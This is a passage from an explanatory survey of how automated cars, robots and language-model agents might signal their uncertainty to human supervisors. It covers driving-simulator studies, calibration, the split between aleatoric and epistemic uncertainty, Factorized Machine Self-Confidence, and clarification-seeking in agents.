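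*Automation transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) details both the benefits and the drawbacks. In the study, 34 drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while they searched for targets on a tablet. One group saw an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, with a number that rose from 50 beats per minute in clear weather to 140 in thick fog. The panel flashed red for half a second whenever the rate increased. Near the end, the car signalled the driver to take over seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, while another car was passing on the right.

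| Average result | With heartbeat display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time until the driver first steered or used a pedal | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Reported effort, on a seven-point scale | 5.53 | 3.71 |

The drivers with the display kept further from a collision and swerved less sharply, by 0.77 and 0.96 standard deviations. Psychologists would call these differences medium and large, though the sample was small and each driver met only one failure. The difference in reaction time could be due to chance. The display seems to have helped mainly by making drivers more aware of the traffic before they took over. When Kunze and colleagues froze the simulation halfway through and asked about the surroundings, drivers with the display answered about 68% of the questions correctly, and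 the others 49%.

Drivers who had the display also reported less trust as the fog thickened, and they looked at the road more often. The other drivers' trust did not vary with the fog, although they could have seen it by looking up.

However, drivers with the display solved fewer of the search tasks, even when it showed the lowest uncertainty, and they spent about 12% of their viewing time on it shortly before the handover. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues recommend displays that a driver can notice without looking straight at them. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) addresses the same problem with three designs for drivers who are doing another task on a head-up display, which projects information into their view of the road.

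A single signal may also be easier to understand. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) tested a display with separate warnings for steering and speed in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*. Their pilot participants struggled with the concepts of system uncertainty and reliability, so the researchers asked about "urgency" instead. People who find one kind of uncertainty difficult may not want two, although the participants' difficulty was only with the wording of a sorting task.

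The simulator studies compared a single signal with no signal or with an alarm. None tested it against an epistemic signal or a display of both kinds, so they show that drivers benefit from a warning but not which warning is best. The heartbeat study does suggest a danger in showing only the epistemic part. If the system had already learned from many foggy drives, such a display might have shown little uncertainty in fog, just when the drivers needed to look up.

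### Scripted signals

Kunze and colleagues tied the heartbeat's rate directly to the visibility they had programmed, not to an estimator's output, and the rate was at its maximum for the 40 seconds before the car failed. Beller and colleagues likewise chose how reliable the automation would be. Such experiments can show what drivers do with a good signal, but not that a real car could produce one.

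A real signal would sometimes stay low before a failure and would often be high when nothing went wrong. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of error would often be followed by no error. If a driver takes over whenever the chance of a mistake is 5%, 19 out of 20 takeovers will look unnecessary afterwards. They are still worthwhile under the assumptions above, but the driver may doubt that after the tenth one, and people who get many false alarms tend to start ignoring them. A 20-minute drive with one failure can't test whether drivers would keep responding after months of such warnings.

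Jansen and colleagues did use real neural networks, partly so that their own choices would not shape the signal. They showed 50 people films of real drives, twice a day for three days. The software coloured the vehicles and people it detected and put an icon above each pedestrian to show whether it expected that person to cross. Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days, but the detections and predictions were inconsistent, and participants had mixed reactions to them. The participants played passengers in a fully automated car and never had to take over. The experiment therefore shows that real outputs are less consistent than a scripted heartbeat, but not how drivers would intervene in response to them.

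### Calibration

The handover rule works only if the estimate is calibrated. This means that when the system reports a 5% chance of a mistake, it makes one about 5% of the time. If the real chance is 10% whenever the system reports 1%, a driver who follows the rule will watch when she should take over.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate overconfidence with two photographs that a neural network mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. A network that is 83% confident should be wrong about one time in six, so two such mistakes do not prove bad calibration. To test calibration, researchers group many predictions by their reported confidence and count how many in each group are wrong. Chuan Guo and colleagues did this in 2017 and found that modern neural networks were often overconfident. They largely corrected this by dividing each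 network's internal scores by a constant, which they chose using data that the network had not trained on.

A more serious objection to a single estimate is that its calibration can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on data that differed more and more from the training data. Calibration generally worsened as the difference grew, and good calibration on ordinary data did not guarantee good calibration on the altered data. Ensembles performed best overall. When an ensemble's members disagree, their average prediction becomes less confident, so the single estimate reflects some of the epistemic uncertainty. But averaging does not help when all the members make the same mistake, as they might with the inflatable on its rope.

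A test on ordinary cases can easily miss the failure. Suppose a system reports a 2% chance of a mistake in each of 10,000 cases, of which 100 are unfamiliar:

| Cases | Number | Mistakes expected at 2% | Actual mistakes | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,900 | 198 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 2 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 2% |

The estimate is perfectly calibrated over all the cases, but a supervisor who relied on it would underestimate the danger in the unfamiliar cases by a factor of 25. If her threshold for taking over were 3.6%, she would not take over in any of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a similar point about medicine, where a patient wants to know how reliable her own test result is rather than the test's average reliability.

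Supporters of a single estimate can reply that engineers can at least test for this failure, because each prediction eventually turns out to be right or wrong and they can count the mistakes. Regret is harder to check because it depends on the true probabilities, which nobody observes. In the example, anyone who kept a separate record of the unfamiliar cases would soon notice the problem, since the first ten would typically include about five mistakes instead of the expected 0.2.

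Checking small probabilities takes more cases. If a system reports a 2% chance of a mistake in each of 1,000 similar cases, we should expect about 20 mistakes, but luck could easily produce anything from 11 to 29. For the three-sensor car, Werling and colleagues obtained their estimate from 1,000 encounters by testing each sensor. They calculate that testing the braking system as a whole would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to support the same estimate. They also describe an international safety standard, ISO 21448, under which manufacturers keep monitoring cars on the road and use what they find to improve them.

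Monitoring comes too late for the first driver who meets a new kind of failure. It also requires somebody to pick out the unfamiliar cases, because the error rate over all 10,000 would look fine. An epistemic estimate might help the engineers find them, even if the driver never sees it. The software could then raise the reported chance of a mistake whenever a case looked unfamiliar, and the driver would still read only one number. But until the engineers had records of similar cases, they would have to guess how much to raise it.

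## The case for showing both kinds separately

A driver can carry on, watch closely or take over, but she can also slow down or leave a bigger gap. Supporters of showing both kinds of uncertainty argue that the last two actions work much better against aleatoric uncertainty than against epistemic uncertainty.

Take the fog and the unfamiliar object again. In both situations the chance of a mistake is 5%, a mistake costs 1,000 and taking over costs 20. Suppose that slowing down costs 5. In the fog, a slower car can stop within the distance its camera covers, so the chance of a mistake might fall to 0.5%. Beside the object, the software has as little to go on at 20 mph as at 40, and the chance might fall only to 4%. The expected costs are then:

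| Situation | Carry on | Slow down | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 50 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar object | 50 | 5 + 40 = 45 | 20 |

A driver who sees only "5%" cannot tell whether she is in the fog or beside the object. If the two situations are equally common, she does best to take over every time, for an average loss of 20. If the display also shows the kind of uncertainty, she can slow down in the fog and take over beside the object, for an average loss of 15. A correct label therefore reduces her average loss by 5 per warning. When the label is wrong, she takes over in the fog and slows down beside the object, for an average loss of 32.5. With these figures, a label that is wrong more than about 29% of the time is worse than none.

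The same reasoning suggests different responses for other supervisors:

| Supervisor | Response to noise | Response to ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Slow down, leave a bigger gap | Take over, or let the car stop somewhere safe |
| Drone supervisor | Fly further from obstacles, switch on another sensor | Halt the drone or fly it by hand, and keep similar drones away |
| Clinician | Repeat the scan or order a different test | Set aside the software's reading and ask a specialist |

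In each case of ignorance, the engineers can also collect examples of the new situation and retrain the system.

A safety margin works for noise because the system has learned how large the noise usually is. If gusts rarely push a drone more than two metres off course, keeping it five metres from a wall covers nearly all of them. Nobody can calculate a margin that way for a situation the system has not learned. Drones that run the same software also lack the same knowledge, so one drone's warning about a new type of crane may be a reason to recall the whole fleet.

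These responses are only defaults. Slowing down beside an unfamiliar object at least gives the driver more time to look at it. In the hospital example, the uncertainty about the blurred scans came mostly from noise, but the radiologist should still have read them herself because she had the patient's notes.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder have developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a system that gives a supervisor separate reasons for doubting a robot. "Self-confidence" here means a machine's estimate of its own ability to do a task. In an earlier version, which Andrew Hutchins and colleagues published in 2015, experts had to enter the confidence values by hand. The Colorado system calculates them from the robot's planning software.

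*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains the system with the example of a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. A human supervisor, who knows little about how the truck works, approves or cancels each run before it starts. The truck's software has a model of the task that lists the possible positions of the truck and the gang, and the chance that each move leads to each new position. The truck loses 100 points for every step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and it gains 1,000 on arrival. A program called a solver searches for the plan with the highest expected total score.

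The system has five factors. They don't correspond exactly to the two kinds of uncertainty, but most lean towards one:

| Factor | Question | Nearest kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | If the model and the plan are sound, how good are the likely results? | Aleatoric |
| Solver quality | Has the solver found a good plan? | Epistemic, reducible with more computing |
| Model and data validity | Does the model match the world? | Epistemic, about the world |
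| Alignment with user intent | Is this the task the user wanted? | Epistemic, about the user |
| Historical performance | How have similar tasks gone before? | Either |

Israelsen and colleagues have fully implemented only the first two.

Outcome assessment begins with a standard, the lowest total that the supervisor would accept. If the standard is zero, the truck has to arrive uncaught within ten steps. The software simulates the run many times, typically 1,000 or 10,000, drawing chance events from its model. It then works out the average gain, G, by adding up every amount above the standard and dividing by the number of runs. It calculates the average shortfall, S, in the same way from the amounts below. In its simplest form, the score is

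score = (G − S) / (G + S)

The score is −1 if every run ends below the standard and +1 if every run ends above it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs end 500 points above the standard and 400 end 1,000 points below it. Then G is 300, S is 400 and the score is about −0.14. The truck succeeds in 60% of the runs, but the failures are bad enough to make the score negative.

The simulated runs vary because of chance events, so this factor is the closest to aleatoric uncertainty, but it does not measure it. In one of the example road networks, the truck cannot reach its destination without being caught, and the score is −1 even though the outcome is certain. A moderately positive score can also result from either a rare disaster or frequent small disappointments, so the score alone may not distinguish them.

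### How the system rates a plan

Solver quality is harder to calculate. The truck often has no time to search every possible plan, so its solver examines only some of them. The result can't be compared with the best possible plan, because a truck that could find that plan would use it. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) gets around this with a method from research that predicts how long a program will need to solve a problem.

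Before the truck goes into service, engineers run a "trusted" solver on many sample tasks, ideally with far more computing time than the truck will have. They simulate its plans and record the rewards, then train a model to predict the trusted solver's reward on a new task. In the doughnut example, this model consists of two neural networks, one for the average reward and one for the spread of rewards. The engineers trained them on 341 random road networks, with the number of junctions and the chance that the truck goes where its software steers it as inputs.

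On the truck, the software simulates its own plan and compares the rewards with that prediction:

gap = ± √(difference in average reward / range of rewards) × H

H is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The gap is positive if the truck's plan earns more than the trusted solver's. The first term keeps the gap small when the difference in reward is trivial. If one plan reliably earns 1 point and the other 2, H is nearly 1, but on tasks where rewards range from −1,000 to 1,000 the gap is only about 0.02. The software then converts the gap to a scale from 0 to 2, on which 1 means the plan is as good as the trusted solver's.

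Israelsen and colleagues tested solvers that planned different numbers of moves ahead. In a network of 13 junctions, those that planned six to ten moves ahead did about equally well. In a network of 45 junctions, solvers that planned seven or ten moves ahead did much worse than one that planned 25 ahead. A truck with a good record in a small town could therefore plan badly in a larger one, and the supervisor could use the solver score to spot this before the truck left.

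One of their examples makes a good case for separate scores. In a network with several escape routes, the solver had not finished its search, and every simulated run ended below zero. The outcome score was −1, the same as in the network with no way out. A supervisor who saw only that score would cancel both deliveries. If she also saw a low solver score for the truck in the network with escape routes, she could give it more time to plan.

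### The missing factor

Both scores depend on the model being right. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush. If the model isn't updated, the simulated gang will keep chasing, and both scores could be high as the truck drives into the ambush. The model and data validity factor should reveal this kind of ignorance, which the inflatable also causes.

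The proposed test measures how probable the events of earlier runs were according to the model. If many were improbable, the model is probably wrong. But a truck has no records from a new town before its first run there, when the supervisor may need the test most. The Colorado group has used a limited version, called a surprise index, during a task. If events become too improbable, the robot recalculates its outcome score.

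In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues propose a more direct check. The robot tracks whether the assumptions behind its programming hold, which comes close to a signal of ignorance. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex robot depends on a huge number of assumptions and that designers cannot know in advance which will matter. They admit that their own system has a similar limit, because it can detect only what its designers built it to look for.

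### Tests with supervisors

Brett Israelsen tested the two working factors on people for his 2019 doctoral thesis. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, report that 255 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person decided 40 times whether to send the doughnut truck. Some saw ratings for the outcome, the solver or both, and a control group saw neither. Successful deliveries raised their pay, captures reduced it a lot and cancellations reduced it a little.

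People who saw both ratings completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, a statistically significant difference. Israelsen and Ahmed describe the ratings' effect as strong on people's scores, weaker on trust and negligible on decision time, but they give no figures for these effects.

This is good evidence that two ratings can be better than one, but it does not show that people respond differently to noise and ignorance. The supervisors could only approve or cancel, and could not, for instance, give a struggling solver more time. The second rating presumably helped them predict whether the truck would get through, since successes in the simulated networks were more common when both scores were high. A single chance of success, calculated from both scores, might have helped as much, but the experiment compared two ratings only with one or none. The researchers also assumed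 that the truck's model described the task perfectly, so the supervisors never had to deal with ignorance of the world.

A follow-up study, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), gave participants more choices. They could change how much a robot did by itself and could steer it themselves. They earned a bonus for finishing quickly and for relying on the robot when they thought it appropriate. The robot reported its outcome assessment before some groups of tasks and reported nothing before others. This design tests whether a report helps, but not whether a second report adds anything. Israelsen and colleagues write that later experiments on navigation and search, including one that compared real reports with random ones, had similar results to the doughnut study.

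### Autonomous aircraft

The Colorado group and its partners have since applied outcome assessment to uncrewed aircraft. Draper, a US engineering company involved in the work, describes a simulated mission to collect data from a radio tower without being detected by an adversary. The aircraft's self-assessment covered detections, data collected, battery life and surrounding conditions.

Points are an awkward way to combine such different results, so the researchers developed a version called generalized outcome assessment, which ranks them instead. An outcome at the standard counts once towards G, and the weight rises by one for each rank above it. An outcome one rank below the standard counts once towards S, one two ranks below counts twice, and so on. Suppose the forecast for an aircraft is:

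| Outcome, from worst to best | Chance |
|---|---|
| Detected | 10% |
| Undetected, without data | 20% |
| Undetected, with data | 70% |

If the supervisor accepts only the best outcome, G is 0.7 and S is 2 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the score is about 0.27. If she would also accept a safe return without data, G is 2 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.6 and S is 0.1, so the score is about 0.88. The aircraft's prospects are the same in both cases, so a supervisor can't interpret the score unless she knows which outcomes count as acceptable.

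In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) tested this method on an aircraft that had to observe several targets. The assessment reflected changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the most important outcomes. They evaluated the calculation and the computing resources it required, but not its effect on supervisors.

In 2023, Aastha Acharya, Rebecca Russell and Nisar Ahmed published a related method that comes closer to separating noise from ignorance. It forecasts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty over long sequences of a robot's actions. However, Israelsen and colleagues cite it as a way to improve the outcome score, not as a way to show the supervisor the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

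### Separate signals for separate functions

Car displays can also divide uncertainty by function, for example with one signal for steering and another for speed. The driver then knows whether to check her position in the lane or the gap to the car ahead. Such signals do not distinguish noise from ignorance, but they do show the drawbacks of adding detail.

In *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) tested function-specific information in a driving simulator and concluded that designers who add such detail should pay particular attention to workload, which tends to increase. Even the single heartbeat signal had made supervision take more effort.

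Much of that effort came from looking at the instrument panel. Kunze therefore built a display that drivers could notice from the corner of the eye and compared it with the heartbeat in another simulator study. Drivers looked away less often to check the new display and reported less effort, while the benefits for their driving and trust remained. He also designed an augmented-reality display to limit the extra work that function-specific information causes. When people sorted possible signals for that display, they consistently ordered colour changes and animations from low to high uncertainty.

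A designer could use these findings to signal noise and ignorance through different channels, perhaps a colour for one and a vibrating seat for the other. The driver might then need fewer glances than with two gauges, but would still have to remember what each one meant.

### Two gauges or one instruction

Two gauges with three levels each have nine combinations, and a driver would need training to respond to them within seconds. In the fog example, knowing the kind of uncertainty saved 5 per warning. If she lost more than that by missing traffic while reading the second gauge, she would be better off without it.

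Supporters of the split can reply that the software could turn the two estimates into a recommendation with a reason, such as "Slow down: poor visibility" or "Take over: unfamiliar object", so the supervisor would not need to see any gauges. The Colorado researchers Israelsen and Ahmed suggest something similar for their five factors, with a total score that a user could read at a glance and then break down into its parts. Israelsen and colleagues also suggest reporting the worst factor. If the display named that factor, the supervisor could choose a remedy, such as allowing more planning time when the solver score is low.

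Much of the case for a single estimate is consistent with this reply. A car that can recommend slowing down can usually slow down by itself, so the driver only needs to know about the handover. And if the software can estimate the chance of a mistake after each possible action, as in the fog table, it can choose the best action without labelling the kind of uncertainty. The label is most useful when the software cannot make those estimates and has to rely on a general rule, such as handing over whatever is unfamiliar, but even then the software must be able to separate the two kinds.

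The reason for an instruction could still help a supervisor who has information the software lacks. A clinician who reads "Repeat the scan: image too noisy" might realise that the patient cannot lie still, so a second scan would be just as blurred. She could then order a different test. A drone supervisor who reads "Halt: unfamiliar object" might recognise the object as a kite and fly round it. Both would need time to think about the reason, and a clinician usually has more time than a driver who must take over within seven seconds.

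## The case that neither kind is the right quantity

Some researchers conclude that two categories, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", can't cover everything a supervisor wants to know. They object that each word already refers to several quantities, and that none of these takes account of the decision she has to make. The two categories also have no obvious place for a situation the system cannot represent, or for a request that its user left unclear. The Colorado engineers, for example, needed five factors to describe how a robot's plan might fail, and one of them, whether the robot has the task its user wanted, doesn't fit easily into either category.

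### Several quantities under each name

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* lists four quantities that researchers have treated as aleatoric uncertainty. They can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Engineers train a car's software in one town and test it in another. Of the pedestrians who stand at a crossing looking at a phone, 80% step out in the training town and 90% in the test town. The software is too simple to take the phone into account, so even with unlimited data it would output the average for all pedestrians, 50%. It has been trained on little data so far, and the four members of its ensemble output 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%.

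| Possible meaning of "aleatoric uncertainty" | Chance of stepping out | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability of pedestrians in the training town | 80% | 0.72 |
| Unpredictability of pedestrians in the test town | 90% | 0.47 |
| Uncertainty left after unlimited training data | 50% | 1.00 |
| Average entropy of the ensemble members today | 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 0.85 |

"Epistemic" is no clearer. Researchers have used it for the mutual information, which is 0.15 bits here, and for the amount by which unlimited data would reduce the entropy of the prediction. That reduction is zero here, because the ensemble's average is already 50% and would stay there. They have also used it for uncertainty about the network's weights. That uncertainty may not affect the prediction, because many settings of the weights can produce the same output.

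Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper on language models, describe seven schools of thought about the words "epistemic" and "aleatoric" and show that these schools can give opposite answers. Suppose the software has narrowed the inflatable's behaviour down to two possibilities: it always enters the lane, or it never does. The mutual information is then 1 bit, the highest possible value, because the two possibilities contradict each other completely. Lisa Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the number of plausible explanations shrinks, which would put it close to zero here because only two are left. Other researchers measure how far an input lies from the training data, so their answer depends on how many similar objects that data contains. An "epistemic" gauge on a dashboard could therefore read full or empty in the same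 situation, depending on which definition the carmaker's engineers chose.

### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from the decision instead. They list the available actions and the loss from each action under each possible outcome. The system's probabilities then give every action an expected loss, and the uncertainty is the expected loss of the best one:

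uncertainty = lowest expected loss among the available actions

If some action works well whatever happens, there is no uncertainty in this sense, however unpredictable the outcome.

The usual measures turn out to belong to particular decisions, a result that Bickford Smith and colleagues credit to the statistician Philip Dawid. Suppose the software has to guess a distance, and its loss is the squared error. It gives even odds that a pedestrian is 10 or 14 metres away. The expected loss of a guess g is

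½(g − 10)² + ½(g − 14)² = (g − 12)² + 4

The best guess is the mean, 12 metres, and its expected loss is 4, the variance. The same holds for any set of probabilities, because the mean minimises the expected squared error and the variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

Now suppose the software has to announce the probability that a pedestrian will step out, and its loss is the log loss. If it puts the chance at p and announces q, its expected loss is

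−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)

If an event has probability p = 20%, announcing 50% gives an expected log loss of 1 bit, and announcing 10% gives about 0.79 bits. Announcing 20% gives the lowest expected loss, about 0.72 bits. In general, the lowest expected log loss is the entropy, H(p).

So variance suits someone who has to guess a number, and entropy suits someone who has to publish odds. A driver supervising a car does neither. Her loss comes from a missed takeover or from an unnecessary one. With the costs used earlier, 1,000 for a mistake and 20 for taking over, the formula becomes

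uncertainty = the smaller of p × 1,000 and 20

where p is the chance that the car will make a mistake.

| Chance of a mistake | Entropy (bits) | Driver's uncertainty | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 | Carry on |
| 2% | 0.14 | 20 | Either |
| 50% | 1.00 | 20 | Take over |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 20 | Take over |

Entropy is as low when a car is almost certain to fail as when it is almost certain to cope. If the probability of failure rose from 2% to 99.9%, the reading on an entropy gauge would rise and then fall, although the driver should do the same thing throughout.

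The same approach offers a replacement for the epistemic part. Bickford Smith and colleagues ask how far the uncertainty would be expected to fall after some specified new data. For the driver, the new data might be another second of camera footage. Suppose the ensemble has two models and the footage would reveal which of them is right:

| Chance of a mistake, by model | Epistemic estimate (bits) | Expected loss now | Expected loss after the footage |
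|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% | 0.21 | 20 | 20 |
| 0% and 4% | 0.02 | 20 | 10 |

When the models output 10% and 60%, the driver should take over whichever model is right, so the footage doesn't help her. When they output 0% and 4%, the footage halves her expected loss, because half the time it shows that she can safely leave the car alone. Yet the epistemic estimate is ten times higher in the first case.

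Which uncertainty counts as reducible also depends on which data the system will get and how it learns from them. One possible definition of reducible uncertainty is whatever unlimited data would remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend paying less attention to the split between this and the remaining uncertainty, since nobody has unlimited data.

For a plain choice between carrying on and taking over, this approach gives the same instruction as the handover rule and needs the same estimate of p. It is more useful when some mistakes are more serious than others. If hitting a plastic bag counts as a loss of 10 and hitting a cyclist as a loss of 1,000, a 5% chance of each gives expected losses of 0.5 and 50. A display that showed only the chance of a mistake would read 5% in both cases.

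Like the handover rule, this approach works only if the system's probabilities are calibrated. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign that a model can be trusted, and that engineers have to test it against something outside the model.

### Things the model has no concept of

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, the Bosch engineers Gansch and Adee (2023) propose a third category, ontological uncertainty, which they define as a model's complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system.

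They explain it with an imaginary universe of two planets. If an astronomer knows only how often each planet is in each region of space, her uncertainty about its position at a given moment is aleatory. If she calculates the orbits with Newton's laws but treats lumpy planets as points, her results are slightly wrong. That uncertainty is epistemic, and she knows how to reduce it. Then the planets move in a way that contradicts both models, because of a third planet that neither includes. Refining her figures for the two known planets won't solve the problem, so she has to rebuild the models to include the third.

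Suppose a car's software labels every patch of the scene as road, vehicle, person or fixed object, and part of the street has collapsed, leaving a hole. The probabilities of the four labels must add up to 100%, so the software cannot give any probability to "hole". If every member of its ensemble confidently labels the hole as a dark patch of road, entropy and disagreement will both be close to zero. The inflatable was an easier case because the software could at least represent an object that might or might not move.

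Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model's accuracy as an epistemic matter and its correctness as an ontological one, and suggest that people can tell the two apart by how much new behaviour surprises them. A critic could argue that being unaware of gaps in a model is still ignorance that a better model would remove, so ontological uncertainty is only a part of epistemic uncertainty.

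Ontological uncertainty differs in practice from epistemic uncertainty, whatever label it is given. Gansch and Adee list neural networks that output their epistemic uncertainty, along with overlapping sensors, among the methods for tolerating uncertainty. They write that such methods can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because engineers can build only a limited amount of knowledge into the car. They prefer monitoring cars in use and updating the software, although an update would come too late for the first driver to reach the hole.

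### Requests that a person can clarify

Some researchers who study language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks such as booking travel or editing files, also question the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The supervisor of an agent is often the person who gave the instruction and may have left something out. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. As evidence that such gaps are common, they cite Sewon Min and colleagues (2020), who found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of real Google searches.

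Kirchhof and colleagues argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" lose their meaning in a conversation. When the question arrives, the uncertainty looks aleatoric, as it did for "Who won the race?" But the agent can ask the user which country she means, so the uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. If the agent decides to ask nothing more, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again, until the agent finds another question to ask. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen treated the classification as the modeller's choice, and in a conversation that choice can change with every message.

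The request itself can be uncertain even when the agent could carry out any version of it perfectly. In the notation of Kirchhof and colleagues, simplified to a list of possible tasks,

chance of a response = sum over tasks of (chance of that response for the task × chance that the user meant the task)

An agent told to "delete the old reports" may be able to delete files easily but have little information about which reports count as old. A user who saw a gauge showing high uncertainty would not learn from it that she could clarify which reports she meant with one word.

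Kirchhof and colleagues therefore want agents to ask follow-up questions and to describe any remaining uncertainty in words, saying which possibilities are left, why the agent can't choose between them, and what information would help. A follow-up question is in effect a small handover, in which the agent returns one decision to the user and keeps the rest. But users will lose interest if they get too many questions, and they may not know the missing detail themselves.

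Defenders of the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty could add a third kind, the uncertainty that a clarification would remove, as Vashurin and colleagues do. That would deal with the problem, but the defenders would be conceding that two kinds were not enough.

### Questions with several right answers

Some questions need no clarification but have more than one right answer. For example, "Elsa" and "Anna" are both correct answers to "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?" Many methods estimate a language model's uncertainty by how much its answers vary. The best known is semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If a model answers "Elsa" two times out of three and "Anna" otherwise, its semantic entropy is 0.92 bits, even though every answer is correct.

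Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, measured how much this matters. For two collections of questions with several answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, they estimated how often each answer should occur from how often Wikipedia supports it. For one question, their searches found 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the right proportions were 67% and 33%. They defined the true epistemic uncertainty as the divergence between these proportions and the model's, which is the model's regret under the log loss. Then they checked how often an estimate of this uncertainty put two questions in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5.

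| Estimate | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several (MAQA) | Several (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of Gemma 3-12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Small network that reads Gemma's internal signals | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Across all the models and methods tested, scores on MAQA ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When the answers varied most, many estimates were worse than guessing.

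Tomov and colleagues also prove that no calculation based only on a model's answer probabilities can solve the problem. Splitting the probability evenly between two answers is exactly correct if both are right and equally common, but shows ignorance if only one is right. Ensembles have the same difficulty. If each member is certain of a different right answer, the members disagree as much as possible, yet their average may be exactly correct.

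However, their measure of truth is open to objection because it penalises a model that always answers "Elsa", even though a supervisor who wants any correct answer would be satisfied with it. The low scores therefore partly reflect a penalty that doesn't matter to her.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoided this by accepting any valid answer. They tested 16 methods on five models with 539 questions of each of three types: clear questions with one answer, questions with several answers, and questions with a necessary detail removed. Their score is 1 if discarding the most uncertain answers first works as well as knowing which answers are wrong, and 0 if it works no better than discarding answers at random. When questions had several valid answers instead of one, the average score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 for semantic entropy and from 0.61 to 0.26 for a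 method that asks the model to state its own confidence. On average, both methods still worked better than discarding answers at random.

Unclear questions caused the opposite error. The models nearly always picked one interpretation and answered it with apparent confidence, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. A supervisor who relied on a single score would get false alarms when answers varied harmlessly and no alarm when the model misunderstood the question. Goloburda and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and four open models, none of which reasons at length before answering, so newer models may do better.

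### Telling an unclear request from missing knowledge

One method for separating the two comes from Bairu Hou and colleagues (2024), and *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) describes it briefly. The software writes several clarified versions of the user's request and collects the model's answers to each. It can then divide the total entropy:

total = disagreement between versions + average entropy within a version

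Suppose a user asks "What time does the match start?" on a day with two matches. The software writes one version for each match.

| Answers about match A | Answers about match B | Due to the request (bits) | Due to missing knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 pm | Always 8 pm | 1 | 0 |
| Half 3 pm, half 8 pm | Half 3 pm, half 8 pm | 0 | 1 |

The total is 1 bit in both rows, but the agent should ask which match the user means in the top row and look up the time in the bottom row. The arithmetic is the same as for an ensemble, with the labels swapped. Disagreement between models counts as epistemic, whereas Hou and colleagues treat disagreement between clarified versions as aleatoric.

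*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) provides some evidence that software can make this distinction. The researchers sorted highly uncertain questions into those with ambiguous wording, those that exposed a gap in the model's knowledge, and those with both problems. After they clarified every question, the uncertainty fell most for the ambiguous questions and least for the knowledge gaps, as it should if the sorting was sound. Any such method still depends on a person or model thinking of the right clarification.

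*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a simpler technique for agents. A prompt makes the agent report its confidence in its next action separately from its uncertainty about the request, so that it can ask for clarification when the request is unclear. Matsnev tested five models on simulated household tasks and scored them with F1, which is higher when the agent asks about unclear tasks and lower when it asks needless questions. The average score was 73% higher than with one existing method and 36% higher than with another.

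Detecting the problem may be easier than getting a model to act on it. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), language models can recognise many ambiguous questions when told to analyse them, but rarely ask for clarification when told to answer. Giving the models relevant documents made their answers more accurate but made the models less likely to ask. Most of this evidence comes from single questions. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) call for a new framework for agents that work over many steps.

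### How often leading models guess

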